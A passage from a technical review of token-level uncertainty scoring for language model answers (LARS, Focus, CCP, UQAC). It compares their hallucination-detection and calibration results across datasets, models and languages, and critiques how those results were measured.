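LARS beats the best hand-made score on TriviaQA when trained on about 1,000 questions with known answers, and it keeps improving with more. Each question supplies up to six different answers, so 1,000 questions can mean several thousand labelled examples, and a person or program has to judge each one. CSL needs about as many questions to choose its heads.

Yaldiz and colleagues also tried to avoid reference answers altogether. Llama 3 8B answered the training questions, and a "teacher" model judged those answers from its own knowledge. This produces many wrong labels, but LARS still learned from them:

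| Teacher | AUROC of the teacher's own judgement | AUROC of LARS trained on its labels |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.746 | 0.837 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.635 | 0.809 |

For comparison, LARS reaches 0.872 with GPT-3.5's reference-based labels, and the best hand-made score reaches 0.799. Training on many examples can average out a teacher's scattered mistakes, but it would reproduce consistent ones. LARS also has the token probabilities, which the teacher lacks. The second row is more striking because the same 8-billion-parameter model wrote and judged the answers. However, LARS beats the best hand-made score by only 0.010 in that row, so there is little reason to train it with a weak teacher.

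### New models and new questions

A LARS network trained on one language model's answers remains useful for another's. Yaldiz and colleagues trained a separate network on each of five models' answers to TriviaQA and Natural Questions, then tested each network on all five models' answers. The AUROC for Confidence on TriviaQA was as follows.

| Model answering | Best hand-made score | LARS trained on another model | LARS trained on the same model |
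|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.751 | 0.817–0.852 | 0.858 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.799 | 0.817–0.853 | 0.874 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.747 | 0.810–0.850 | 0.852 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.688 | 0.783–0.799 | 0.831 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.728 | 0.805–0.843 | 0.851 |

Changing the language model lowers LARS's performance by an average of 0.03 on TriviaQA and 0.04 on Natural Questions, but LARS still outperforms the hand-made scores in every combination. This is useful for anyone who replaces a language model often. However, the training and test questions always came from the same datasets, and a question that is hard for one model is often hard for another. Some of the performance that carries over may therefore come from what LARS learned about the questions.

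Switching to a new dataset is a harder test. When Yaldiz and colleagues trained LARS only on Natural Questions and tested it on TriviaQA, it kept between 27% and 61% of its lead over the best hand-made score, depending on the language model. When they trained it on TriviaQA and tested it on Natural Questions, it kept 58% to 69%. Training on both datasets recovers nearly all of the lost lead. For Llama 2 7B on TriviaQA, AUROC is 0.778 after training on Natural Questions, 0.851 after training on TriviaQA and 0.841 after training on both.

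The networks trained on both datasets also work on WebQA, which supplied none of their training data. For Llama 2 7B, LARS raises the result for Confidence from 0.656 with the length-normalised score to 0.715, and it is the best scoring function for all five models. Like the training data, WebQA consists of short factual questions whose answers are mostly names. Yaldiz and colleagues did not train a network on WebQA, so it isn't clear how much performance LARS loses by training on other datasets.

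Most of the advantage disappears on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems. These are the AUROC figures for Confidence:

| Model | Length-normalised | TokenSAR | LARS trained on trivia and search questions | LARS trained on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.570 | 0.579 | 0.603 | 0.720 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.686 | 0.719 | 0.684 | 0.836 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.567 | 0.619 | 0.630 | 0.708 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.556 | 0.579 | 0.576 | 0.706 |
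| Llama 2 13B | 0.615 | 0.636 | 0.635 | 0.738 |

Yaldiz and colleagues write that LARS still outperforms the other scoring functions here for every model except Llama 3 8B, but in their figures TokenSAR is also marginally ahead for Gemma 7B and Llama 2 13B. TokenSAR is ahead for the same three models by PRR. With about a thousand test problems, differences of 0.001 and 0.003 are effectively ties, so LARS is clearly best for at most two models. Yaldiz and colleagues suggest that a network trained on names is poorly prepared to handle numbers. Training on arithmetic helps a great deal, so the design works for such problems, but a user needs labelled examples of the task.

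### Choosing a cut-off

Transfer poses a further difficulty that AUROC does not measure. A system needs a threshold to withhold doubtful answers, and a threshold that suits one kind of question may not suit another. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues tested this for 19 uncertainty methods in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (2025). On 500 questions, they chose the threshold that would catch a given share of the wrong answers. They then applied it to 1,000 TriviaQA questions and measured the gap between the share caught and the target, averaged over all targets from 0 to 100%.

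| Model and score | Threshold from TriviaQA | From Natural Questions | From GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, length-normalised | 0.030 | 0.093 | 0.103 |
| Llama 3 8B, LARS | 0.035 | 0.117 | 0.130 |
| GPT-4o-mini, length-normalised | 0.055 | 0.035 | 0.049 |
| GPT-4o-mini, LARS | 0.048 | 0.125 | 0.289 |

LARS does well when the threshold comes from the dataset it is tested on, but with GPT-4o-mini and a threshold from GSM8K, it misses the target by an average of 29 percentage points, the worst result of any method in that test. A system designed to catch 80% of errors might catch about half of them, or might withhold nearly every answer. A scorer that responds to the text naturally runs this risk, because an unfamiliar kind of answer can shift all its scores up or down together. Such a shift leaves the ranking within a dataset unchanged, so it would not show up in AUROC or PRR.

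### Other languages

To test the objection about language, Yaldiz and colleagues machine-translated TriviaQA into Turkish, German and Spanish. They had Llama 3 8B answer the questions in each language and trained a new LARS network on each set of answers. They report the results as AUROC for predictive entropy.

| Scoring function | English | Turkish | German | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length-normalised | 0.747 | 0.692 | 0.710 | 0.701 |
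| MARS | 0.801 | 0.695 | 0.728 | 0.723 |
| TokenSAR | 0.793 | 0.720 | 0.758 | 0.750 |
| LARS | 0.864 | 0.814 | 0.827 | 0.835 |

The objection fits MARS well, since its gain over the length-normalised score is 0.054 in English but only 0.003 in Turkish and about 0.02 in German and Spanish. TokenSAR loses some of its gain in Turkish but none in German or Spanish, so dependence on an English-oriented model is not always a serious handicap.

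LARS gains between 0.117 and 0.134 in every language. The result is more impressive because RoBERTa-base is an English model, but each network had about 13,000 translated questions to adapt with. The experiment shows that retraining works in these languages, but it doesn't test whether a network trained in English would work in Turkish. In a language with few labelled questions, the obstacle becomes a lack of training data instead of a lack of helper models. Translation could supply the data if the translations are good enough.

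### Learned scores for questions with images

Later researchers have extended LARS to models that answer questions about pictures. *HARMONY* (2025) adds the model's hidden activations to the token-level information and reports significant gains over LARS on three datasets, one of them medical. For each dataset, it trains and tests on questions from that same dataset.

*Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Binz, Soudani and Hasibi, 2026) introduces LeMUQ, a method for systems that receive a picture, a question and a passage retrieved from Wikipedia. LeMUQ computes the probability of every answer token four times: with the full input, without the picture, without the passage, and without either. For example, if a model answers "Canary Islands" to "Where is this bird commonly found?" and that answer is just as probable without the picture, the model may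 not have identified the bird. LeMUQ starts its training from the published LARS weights, but it places four probability vectors after each token instead of one and includes the retrieved passage in its input.

Binz and colleagues tested two models on two datasets with three retrieval methods, using 15,000 training questions and 2,000 test questions per dataset. Averaged over these 12 settings, the original LARS network, without retraining, has an AUROC of 0.730, compared with 0.752 for predictive entropy with ten sampled answers. Retraining LARS for each setting raises its average to 0.843, and LeMUQ reaches 0.880. Removing any one of LeMUQ's four sets of probabilities, including those with which the model wrote the answer, lowers the average only slightly, to between 0.873 and 0.879, so no single set explains its lead over LARS.

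These gains may depend on how Binz and colleagues judged correctness. They counted an answer as right only if it matched the reference exactly, so a true answer with an extra word would be marked wrong. Only 13.7% of answers matched. A trained scorer can learn which forms of answer tend to match, while predictive entropy does not use that information.

The transfer tests again show how much LARS depends on familiar questions. When Binz and colleagues trained it on one of their datasets and tested it on the other, its average AUROC was 0.709, below the 0.752 of predictive entropy, which needs no training. LeMUQ averaged 0.767 in the same test. When they changed the model instead of the dataset, LARS averaged 0.778 and LeMUQ 0.763. LeMUQ fell behind only when it was trained on answers from Qwen3-VL-4B and tested on those from LLaVA-1.5-7B, where it averaged 0.699 against 0.776 for LARS. Binz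 and colleagues suggest that LeMUQ had learned a pattern of probabilities specific to Qwen. The additional probabilities therefore help with unfamiliar questions but can make the scorer more dependent on the model that produced them.

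## Focus and Claim-Conditioned Probability: keywords and claims in longer answers

LARS, like the methods before it, gives one score to a whole answer, which suits a question with a one-line reply. A biography contains dozens of statements, usually some right and some wrong. In *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification*, Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2024) had Vicuna-13b write 100 biographies of famous people. Each contained about 36 claims, and an automatic fact-checker found no support in Wikipedia for about eight of them. A single score for the biography can't show which claims are unsupported. Separate token probabilities can't either, because one token is usually too small to carry a meaning, as *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) points out.

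Focus and Claim-Conditioned Probability (CCP) fall between these extremes. *Enhancing Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection with Stronger Focus* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) introduced Focus, which scores each sentence by its names and other nouns. CCP, from Fadeeva and colleagues, scores claims one at a time and changes the token probabilities before combining them.

### How Focus scores a sentence

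Zhang and colleagues wanted to check text from GPT-3, which returned only the five highest token probabilities at each step and no attention weights. They therefore run the finished text through an open model, the proxy, and compute the probability it assigns to each token. These probabilities measure how likely the text is under the proxy rather than GPT-3's own uncertainty, so the method works only if the proxy has learned the relevant facts.

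The open-source library spaCy then picks out the keywords, which are named entities of 18 types, such as people, places and dates, plus all other nouns. Within a sentence, all keyword tokens get the same weight and other tokens get zero. This filter is stricter than MARS, which gives each token at least half the weight it would have under uniform weighting.

The quantity that Focus averages is not just the negative log-probability. For token $l$ it is

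$$h_l=-\log P(s_l\mid s_{<l})+2^{H_l}$$

where $H_l$ is the entropy, in bits, of the proxy's distribution over the next token. The second term is the effective number of options. With natural logarithms, a choice among 16 equally likely tokens adds 2.8 through the first term and 16 through the second. The second term can therefore dominate, although it is the same whichever of the 16 tokens the text contains.

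Focus next passes uncertainty forward, because a false statement becomes more probable once the text has made it. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, GPT-3 claims that the gymnast Mackenzie Caquatto competed at the 2012 Olympics, which is untrue, and later repeats the claim. The proxy gives "2012" a much higher probability the second time. To correct for this, Focus adds to each keyword's score a share of the scores of the keywords before it:

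$$\hat h_l=h_l+\gamma\sum_{m<l,\;m\in K}a_{lm}\,\hat h_m$$

Here $K$ is the set of keywords, and $a_{lm}$ is the highest attention that any head in any layer gives from token $l$ to token $m$, rescaled so that the values for earlier keywords add up to 1. The constant $\gamma$ is usually 0.9. In another example, one sentence places an Indian politician at the United Nations in 1951, and the next nearly repeats it but gives the year as 1952. The second sentence's score rises from 1.36 to 53.53.

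The formula itself causes part of these large increases. If every keyword has a base score of 5 and attends only to the keyword before it, the first four scores are 5, 9.5, 13.6 and 17.2, and later ones approach 50. Later keywords therefore look more doubtful, even though the proxy's uncertainty is the same for each.

The last two steps change the probabilities. After "Caquatto was born in", the proxy's options include "West" (for West Chester), "Coral" (for Coral Springs) and "1992". The year has a low probability partly because places take some of the probability, whether or not the year is right. Focus inserts the entity type before each named entity, which here shifts probability toward dates and lowers that of "West" to 0.03. It also discards options with a probability below 0.01. Finally, Focus multiplies each probability by the token's inverse document frequency, which is higher for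 tokens that occur in fewer documents, and rescales the results. This offsets the tendency of language models to give rare words too little probability.

### What each part of Focus adds

Zhang and colleagues tested Focus on WikiBio GPT-3, which contains 1,908 sentences from 238 Wikipedia-style biographies written by GPT-3. People had labelled each sentence as accurate, slightly inaccurate or seriously inaccurate. The first two columns below give the area under the precision-recall curve, in points. This is roughly the average share of flagged sentences that belong to the class in question, as the user flags more sentences. The last column gives the correlation between whole-passage scores and human judgement. SelfCheckGPT, an earlier method, compares a text with further samples from the same model.

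| Score | Inaccurate sentences | Accurate sentences | Correlation for passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's own average negative log-probability | 83.2 | 54.0 | 57.0 |
| SelfCheckGPT, best combination | 87.3 | 61.8 | 69.1 |
| LLaMA-30b as proxy, all tokens | 82.1 | 47.2 | 51.0 |
| with keywords only | 83.0 | 45.8 | 56.1 |
| and propagation | 86.7 | 54.9 | 59.1 |
| and entity types | 88.9 | 65.1 | 76.8 |
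| and word frequency (full Focus) | 89.8 | 65.7 | 77.2 |

Full Focus beats SelfCheckGPT without extra samples. The scores for inaccurate sentences are high partly because such sentences are common, and a random ranking would score their share of the data. Even OPT-125m, a tiny proxy model whose passage scores correlate slightly negatively with human judgement, reaches 73.9.

Keyword selection, the part of Focus that works as a relevance weight, does little to separate accurate from inaccurate sentences. It raises the score by 0.9 points in the first column and lowers it by 1.4 in the second. It is more useful for whole passages, where it raises the correlation by 5 to 13 points for all 22 proxies that Zhang and colleagues tried. With LLaMA-30b, the largest gains come from the entity types, which correct the probabilities, not the weights. Each row adds to the one above it, so the gain attributed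 to each component might have been different in another order.

The other parts are less consistent across proxies. Propagation lowers the passage correlation from 45.8 to 37.9 for LLaMA-13b and from 58.0 to 54.9 for LLaMA-65b. Entity types lower it from 25.5 to 17.8 for GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters. Entity types also make serious errors harder to tell from slight ones, reducing the average score from 15.0 to 4.1 for seriously inaccurate sentences and from 9.7 to 3.8 for slightly inaccurate ones.

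### Sorting the alternatives by meaning

CCP removes the competition between "1992" and "West" more directly. Fadeeva and colleagues distinguish three reasons for a low token probability. The probability may be split between different things to mention next, such as a date or a place, between different wordings, such as "art" and "painting", or between different versions of the fact itself. Only uncertainty about the fact should count against a claim.

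To isolate that doubt, CCP takes the ten most probable words at each position and puts each in place of the word the model wrote. An entailment model, which judges whether one text follows from another, compares the two versions. If the new version entails the original, CCP treats the two words as having the same meaning. If it contradicts the original, the words are rival answers. If the relation is neutral, the alternative belongs to another topic and CCP discards it. With $E$ for the alternatives that entail the original, including the written word itself, and $D$ for those that contradict it,

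$$\text{CCP}(s_l)=\frac{\sum_{k\in E}P(s_l^k\mid s_{<l})}{\sum_{k\in E\cup D}P(s_l^k\mid s_{<l})},\qquad U(\text{claim})=1-\prod_{l\in\text{claim}}\text{CCP}(s_l)$$

where $s_l^k$ is the $k$-th alternative at position $l$, and $U$ is the uncertainty of the claim. The product covers only the words that express the claim. CCP works on whole words, so it compares "1905" with "1907" as years and not digit by digit. Words on a standard list of function words automatically get a value of 1.

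Suppose a model writes "She was a painter born in 1905", and we want to check the claim that she was born in 1905. The probabilities and labels below are invented.

| Word written | Alternatives | Entailment label | CCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| born (0.60) | who (0.40), as in "who was born in" | neutral | 1 |
| in (0.90) | on (0.10) | none, function word | 1 |
| 1905 (0.45) | Vienna (0.40) | neutral | 0.75 |
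| | 1907 (0.15) | contradiction | |

For the year, CCP excludes "Vienna" and equals 0.45/(0.45 + 0.15), or 0.75. If "She" is certain, the claim's uncertainty is 0.25, while the plain product of probabilities would make it 0.76. Labeling "who" an entailment would not change the result, because only a contradiction can lower CCP and "born" would still have a value of 1.

A relevance weight could not have achieved this. Suppose that in a second biography "1905" again has probability 0.45, but "1907" has 0.40 and "Vienna" 0.15. Much more of the uncertainty is now about the year, so CCP falls to 0.53. A weight of 0.5 on the year would turn 0.45 into 0.67 in both biographies. A weight only changes how much a low probability counts, whereas CCP also reflects why it is low, because it uses the probabilities of words that the model did not write.

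### Biographies in four languages

Fadeeva and colleagues had seven language models write biographies and used GPT-4 to split most of the texts into claims. FactScore, the automatic fact-checker, labelled each English claim by checking it against Wikipedia. People labelled samples of claims in the other languages. The table gives AUROC for telling unsupported claims from supported ones. Token entropy is the highest entropy at any word in the claim.

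| Model | Language | CCP | Sequence probability | Perplexity | Token entropy | P(true) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | English | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Vicuna-13b | English | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Jais 13B | English | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | English | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Yi 6B | Chinese | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
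| Jais 13B | Arabic | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4 | Arabic | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Vikhr 7B | Russian | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.58 |

CCP comes first in every row, usually by 0.04 to 0.07. Its lead is only 0.01 for Yi 6B and for GPT-4, and the reported errors are mostly between 0.02 and 0.05. The GPT-4 sample contains only about 15 unsupported claims, so that result is weak evidence. CCP also used only five alternatives per word for the two OpenAI models. With Vicuna-13b, using five instead of ten lowered AUROC by 0.02.

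Even where CCP performs best, many of its flags would be wrong. For Vicuna-13b, its area under the precision-recall curve for unsupported claims is 0.24, compared with about 0.22 for a random ranking. All the methods do worse as biographies get longer, perhaps because models begin with well-known facts before moving to more obscure ones.

Fadeeva and colleagues checked 100 of Vicuna-13b's claims by hand. FactScore's labels were right for 77.2% of them. Against the human labels, CCP has an AUROC of 0.78 and FactScore has 0.72, even though FactScore uses Wikipedia. They conclude that uncertainty scores can be a strong alternative to fact-checking tools. But the sample has only about 30 unsupported claims, so a difference of 0.06 could easily be due to chance.

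Another experiment with Vicuna-13b tests separately the two ways CCP differs from the plain product. Setting the probabilities of function words to 1 and leaving the others unchanged barely affects AUROC, which goes from 0.60 to 0.59. (The paper's main text describes this as a slight improvement, but the appendix shows a slight fall.) Sorting the alternatives by meaning, with function words treated like any others, gives 0.63, and doing both gives 0.66. The differences are within the reported errors, but they suggest that dropping function words helps mainly after the remaining probabilities have been corrected. This is similar to Focus, where keyword selection added less than the entity types.

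### Small words, fragments and split claims

Both methods can discard the word that decides whether a claim is true. "It is not toxic" contains no noun or named entity, so Focus has nothing to average. CCP keeps "toxic" but ignores the model's uncertainty about "not", which is on its function-word list from the NLTK library. The list also includes "before" and "after", which can change the meaning of a historical claim. CCP also misses uncertainty about whether a composer was "an Austrian" or "a German", because it sets the article's value to 1 and "German" is an unlikely alternative after "an".

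Zhang and colleagues met this problem on FRANK, a set of summaries written by small models, where keyword selection worked less well than using every token. They attribute this to errors in predicates, pronouns and prepositions. For that dataset they dropped both keyword selection and the entropy term. To decide whether to do the same, a user would have to know in advance which kinds of error to expect.

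CCP also depends on an entailment model to compare sentence fragments, which in the example above would be something like "She born in 1905" and "She born in 1907". Fadeeva and colleagues tested how much text to supply. AUROC was 0.64 with only the two competing words and 0.66 with the earlier words of the claim added. It fell to 0.59 with the whole sentence up to that point, because the shared text led the entailment model to label too many pairs as entailments. An entailment model with 22 million parameters did as well as one with 350 million.

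Mistakes can enter even earlier, when a language model divides the text into claims and lists the words that express each one. If it omits "1905" from the claim about the birth date, the product leaves out the only doubtful word. If it includes a word from a neighbouring claim, the score includes doubt about something else. Fadeeva and colleagues left about 5% of Vicuna-13b's claims out of the test because matching them to words failed altogether, and a deployed system would have no score for such claims.

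*IUQ* (2026) found that token-based scores become less effective as texts get longer. It therefore proposes asking the model short questions about each claim and computing the scores on the short answers, which avoids the matching step.

### Later tests on entities and claims

Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025), in *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?*, tested both methods on smaller units than claims. They divided 157 biographies by ChatGPT into 18,785 short units, such as "March 9, 1941" or "strategic thinking", and 15% of these were false. Seventeen open models served as proxies. With Llama 3 8B, the results were:

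| Score | AUROC | Area under precision-recall curve |
|---|---|---|
| Negative log-probability | 0.57 | 0.17 |
| Token entropy | 0.57 | 0.18 |
| CCP | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| SAR's token weights | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| Focus | 0.78 | 0.40 |

Focus also performed best for every other model family. However, the units include words such as "he" and "on", which always count as correct and which Focus always scores as zero. If, for illustration, such words made up 40% of the correct units and every false unit contained a keyword, an AUROC of 0.63 on the remaining units would produce the overall 0.78. Focus also has the best precision-recall result, which is less sensitive to these easy cases.

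The test is less fair to CCP. Fadeeva and colleagues had argued against proxies because a proxy's alternatives may differ from those of the model that generated the text. Yeh and colleagues also averaged the token scores within each unit instead of multiplying probabilities, and the formula they give omits the rule for function words.

The counts support the choice of nouns as keywords. False units contained 33.6% of common nouns and 30.9% of proper nouns, but only 11.7% of prepositions. Adjectives, most of which Focus leaves out, were almost as error-prone as nouns, at 28.9%. So Focus can succeed partly by flagging the kinds of words that are often wrong. It missed few false names but also flagged many correct words, including "American" and the film title "A Bronx Tale".

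The share of false words also rises through a sentence, from 9% in the first six words to 36% in the last six. Focus misses fewer errors towards the end of a sentence but raises more false alarms there, as one would expect if its scores build up from keyword to keyword. SAR instead misses many false names. For example, it gives little weight to a second mention of "Santa Cruz", as expected for repeated information.

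CCP does better in a test closer to its original purpose. *Kernel Token Contradiction* (Dentan, Canesse and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on 9,359 human-labelled claims in English, French, German and Spanish from 16 language models. CCP had the best overall AUROC, ahead of SAR, the plain scores and the paper's own method, KTC. But KTC was more precise among the claims with the highest uncertainty, which a user would check first. Up to the point where each method had caught 20% of the false claims, on average 78% of the claims KTC flagged were false, compared with 69% for CCP.

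KTC also checks for contradictions among the model's alternatives, but it uses word counts from Wikipedia instead of an entailment model. It treats two tokens as rivals if they often appear beside the same neighbours, as "699" and "499" do in prices, because one can then replace the other. Its score is high only when several rivals are also probable. Dentan and colleagues chose every method's settings on the test claims themselves, so the exact figures are optimistic. KTC kept its balance of accuracy and speed on 19,884 further claims without new tuning, though these had no human labels.

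Speed is the main practical difference. Fadeeva and colleagues found that CCP added 3% to 8% to the time needed to write a biography, not counting the time to split it into claims. In Dentan and colleagues' tests, the versions of CCP that matched KTC's accuracy added 46% on a graphics processor and up to 369% without one, while KTC added 5.6% without one. Differences in hardware and batching may partly explain why the two CCP estimates differ. Dentan and colleagues left Focus out because it needs attention weights, which fast implementations such as FlashAttention don't return.

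CCP's advantage did not hold when Vazhentsev and colleagues scored whole answers instead of separate claims. It performed worse on average than plain sequence probability, while Focus performed slightly better than perplexity.

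## UQAC: scoring the reasoning tokens an answer depends on

When a language model reasons before it answers, the probability of the final answer is a poor guide to whether that answer is right. Suppose a model works through a word problem for 300 tokens, writes that each jar holds 9 pens, and then gives 9 as its answer. The model will assign that final 9 a probability close to 1, even if an earlier step was wrong. The probability of the whole response includes the earlier steps, but it also includes every restatement and connective phrase, and it shrinks towards zero over hundreds of tokens.

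UQAC, the method of *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain*, scores the answer together with a few reasoning tokens that it seems to depend on. The target is the probability of the answer $a$ given only the question $x$, summed over every reasoning text $r$ the model could have written:

$$P(a\mid x)=\sum_{r}P(a\mid r,x)\,P(r\mid x)$$

Computing this sum is infeasible because the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length. UQAC approximates it from the one text the model wrote.

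### Tracing the answer back

CSL reads attention once, from a verdict prompt to a short answer. UQAC traces attention backwards through the reasoning over repeated steps, starting with the answer tokens as sources. For each source token, it takes the attention weights the model used when predicting that token.

UQAC first corrects these weights by multiplying the attention to the ten most recent tokens by fixed factors, from 0.94 for the tenth-last token down to 0.17 for the last. It also zeroes the attention to the special token that opens the text, because some models attend heavily to it, and then rescales the weights to add up to 1. The ten factors come from one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, answering 1,000 GSM8K training questions, and UQAC uses them for every model and dataset.

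Next, it keeps the 16 heads with the lowest entropy, meaning those that concentrate their attention on the fewest tokens. Unlike CSL's selection, this needs no labelled answers. For each earlier token $t$, UQAC takes the highest corrected weight from any of these heads and adds the results over all sources:

$$\phi_t=\sum_{j\in\text{sources}}\;\max_{h\in H_j}a^{(h)}_{j,t}$$

Here $H_j$ is the set of heads kept for source $j$. Up to three tokens with the highest $\phi$, excluding function words, become the next sources. Once the chain has five tokens, a new token also needs a $\phi$ above 0.5. The search ends when a step finds no new reasoning token.

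A head with concentrated attention is not necessarily relevant. If a head puts 99% of its attention on the last token and the rest on distant ones, 94% is still on the last token after the correction. The head's entropy is very low, so UQAC will tend to keep it.

In this toy example, the probabilities are invented, each number is one token, and at most two tokens are selected per step. A shop has 3 boxes of 12 pens, sells 8 pens, divides the rest among 4 jars and adds 2 pens to each jar. The model writes "3 boxes of 12 make 36. Selling 8 leaves 28. Split among 4 jars, that is 7. Adding 2 gives 9. Answer: 9".

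| Step back | Sources | Tokens found | Their probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 (final answer) | 9 (in the reasoning) | 0.98 |
| 2 | 9 | 7, 2 | 0.97, 0.99 |
| 3 | 7, 2 | 28, 4 | 0.90, 0.99 |
| 4 | 28, 4 | 36, 8 | 0.95, 0.99 |
| 5 | 36, 8 | 3, 12 | 0.98, 0.99 |

The model took the 3 and the 12 from the question, so another step finds nothing new in the reasoning and the chain ends.

### From the chain to a confidence

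UQAC has three versions of the final score. The chain score multiplies the answer's probability by the probabilities of all the chain tokens. If the final 9 has probability 0.99, the chain score is 0.76.

For the filtered score, UQAC sums the cosine similarities between the model's final-layer vector for each chain token and those for the answer tokens. It keeps at most ten chain tokens with a positive total. If this removes the 4 and the 8, the score rises slightly to 0.77.

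The full score adds the probability of reaching the same answer with a different token in the chain:

$$\tilde P(a\mid x)=\sum_{v\in\mathcal S}P(a,v\mid x)$$

The set $\mathcal S$ contains the filtered chain and every variant that replaces one token with an alternative of probability above 0.01. It has seven members on average, and the model can evaluate them in parallel. Suppose "24" could replace "28" with probability 0.08, and the later "7" would then have probability 0.05. If nothing else changed, this variant would add about 0.004 to the score.

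Each version is at least as high as the one before because the filter removes factors below 1 and the sum adds only non-negative terms. Even the full score covers only small changes to one text, so it omits quite different ways of reaching the same answer.

### Better calibration, weaker ranking

The tests cover nine instruction-tuned models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek families. The models answered questions from GSM8K, MATH, which contains competition problems, and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a set of 23 difficult tasks in logic, mathematics and common sense. UQAC needs no training for any of these, whereas LARS needed labelled arithmetic answers to do well on GSM8K.

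The table reports AUROC and expected calibration error (ECE), both in points and averaged over the models. ECE groups answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, giving larger bins more weight. Lower ECE is better. Self-consistency measures agreement among five sampled answers.

| Score | GSM8K AUROC | GSM8K ECE | MATH AUROC | MATH ECE | BBH AUROC | BBH ECE |
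|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the final answer | 60.7 | 48.4 | 73.9 | 43.7 | 66.1 | 38.1 |
| Probability of the whole response | 66.7 | 50.0 | 79.0 | 50.0 | 63.6 | 45.3 |
| Mean token probability, whole response | 61.1 | 41.9 | 69.0 | 41.5 | 59.3 | 42.6 |
| Self-consistency | 66.4 | 28.9 | 79.5 | 15.8 | 79.5 | 31.6 |
| UQAC, chain score | 58.4 | 37.4 | 68.6 | 42.8 | 64.6 | 23.4 |
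| UQAC, filtered score | 60.7 | 28.0 | 68.0 | 21.6 | 65.1 | 22.1 |
| UQAC, full score | 61.3 | 33.6 | 69.5 | 25.8 | 66.7 | 24.2 |

The filtered score is much better calibrated than the other scores that need only one response. For ranking, however, UQAC trails the probability of the whole response by 5 points on GSM8K and almost 10 on MATH. On MATH, even the probability of the final answer alone ranks better. The paper attributes the advantage of the whole-response probability to length, because wrong answers tend to follow longer reasoning and longer texts have lower probabilities. The advantage disappears on BBH, where worked examples in the prompt make response lengths more even.

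The ECE values should be read carefully because each test set contains equal numbers of right and wrong answers. A score that is always near 1 or always near 0 has an ECE of about 50. A score of exactly 0.5 for every answer has a perfect ECE of 0, even though it doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Any change that moves overconfident scores towards the middle can therefore lower ECE without adding information.

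An ablation on three small models tests whether tracing attention is necessary by applying the similarity filter to the whole response instead of the attention chain. This lowers AUROC by only 1 to 2 points on average. ECE is 2.6 points worse on MATH, 0.9 points worse on BBH and practically the same on GSM8K. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, AUROC is higher without attention tracing on both MATH and GSM8K.

### How many tokens, or which ones

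UQAC's scores multiply the probabilities of the selected tokens. In the general weighted formula, each selected token has a weight of 1, so the weights sum to $n$, the number of selected tokens. If $g$ is the geometric mean of the selected probabilities, the score is $g^n$. Like the sequence probability, it falls as tokens are added. With $g=0.95$, it is 0.90 for two tokens and 0.36 for twenty.

The paper's appendix also reports results from averaging the filtered probabilities instead of multiplying them. For the Llama and Gemma models and the smallest Qwen on GSM8K, averaging gives a mean AUROC of 61.8 and a mean ECE of 46.1, while multiplying gives 61.7 and 27.9. Both methods use the same selected tokens and rank answers almost equally well, so nearly all of the difference in calibration comes from multiplying.

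Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Probability Is Not Enough*. They kept the tokens UQAC had selected but replaced their probabilities in two ways. The first variant uses the mean token probability of the whole response, so the score is that mean raised to the power $n$, the number of selected tokens. The second uses one constant for all responses by the same model on the same dataset, so only $n$ can vary. In a pilot study with Qwen2.5 models, both variants were generally better calibrated than UQAC.

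The main experiment also tests the first variant, using eight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on MATH-500 (a sample of MATH) and three sets of contest problems (AMC23, AIME24 and AIME25). The variant has a lower ECE than UQAC in 28 of the 32 settings (23.6 versus 30.8 on average) and a higher AUROC in 29 (66.7 versus 61.6). So the calibration gain does not require the specific probabilities of the selected tokens, and using them seems to make the ranking worse on these problems.

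Li and colleagues compare against the chain score, which is UQAC's worst-calibrated version on GSM8K and MATH. They do not test the filtered score, which is limited to ten tokens, so its token count can vary less.

They conclude that the number of selected tokens may itself be a useful signal, but their figures give little support for using UQAC's count to rank answers. The mean token probability has an AUROC of 72.7, and raising it to the power $n$ reduces this to 66.7. The same step lowers ECE from 42.4 to 23.6, but a fixed power could have done something similar. For example, on a balanced test set, scoring every answer 0.95 gives an ECE of 45, while scoring every answer $0.95^{13}$, or 0.51, gives an ECE of about 1. Neither paper reports testing a fixed $n$, which would show whether the variation in the count matters, or selecting $n$ tokens at random, which would show whether UQAC's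 choice of tokens matters.

### Weights that add up to 1

TokenSAR, CSL and MARS rescale their weights to add up to 1, so their scores are $g$ rather than $g^n$, and including more tokens doesn't automatically lower them. The gains reported for these methods on short answers therefore can't come from the effect that Li and colleagues found. Those gains are also measured in AUROC, which doesn't change when every score is raised to the same power.

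The reasoning experiments also do not show that token probabilities are uninformative in short answers. In a sentence such as "The capital city of Australia is Canberra", the model chooses the answer when it writes the name, so the name's probability can reflect real uncertainty. At the end of a long calculation, the model may only be copying a number it has already derived. But the replacement test would be just as useful for short answers. Shuffling the weights of TokenSAR or CSL among the tokens would leave their total at 1 and show how much the choice of tokens contributes.

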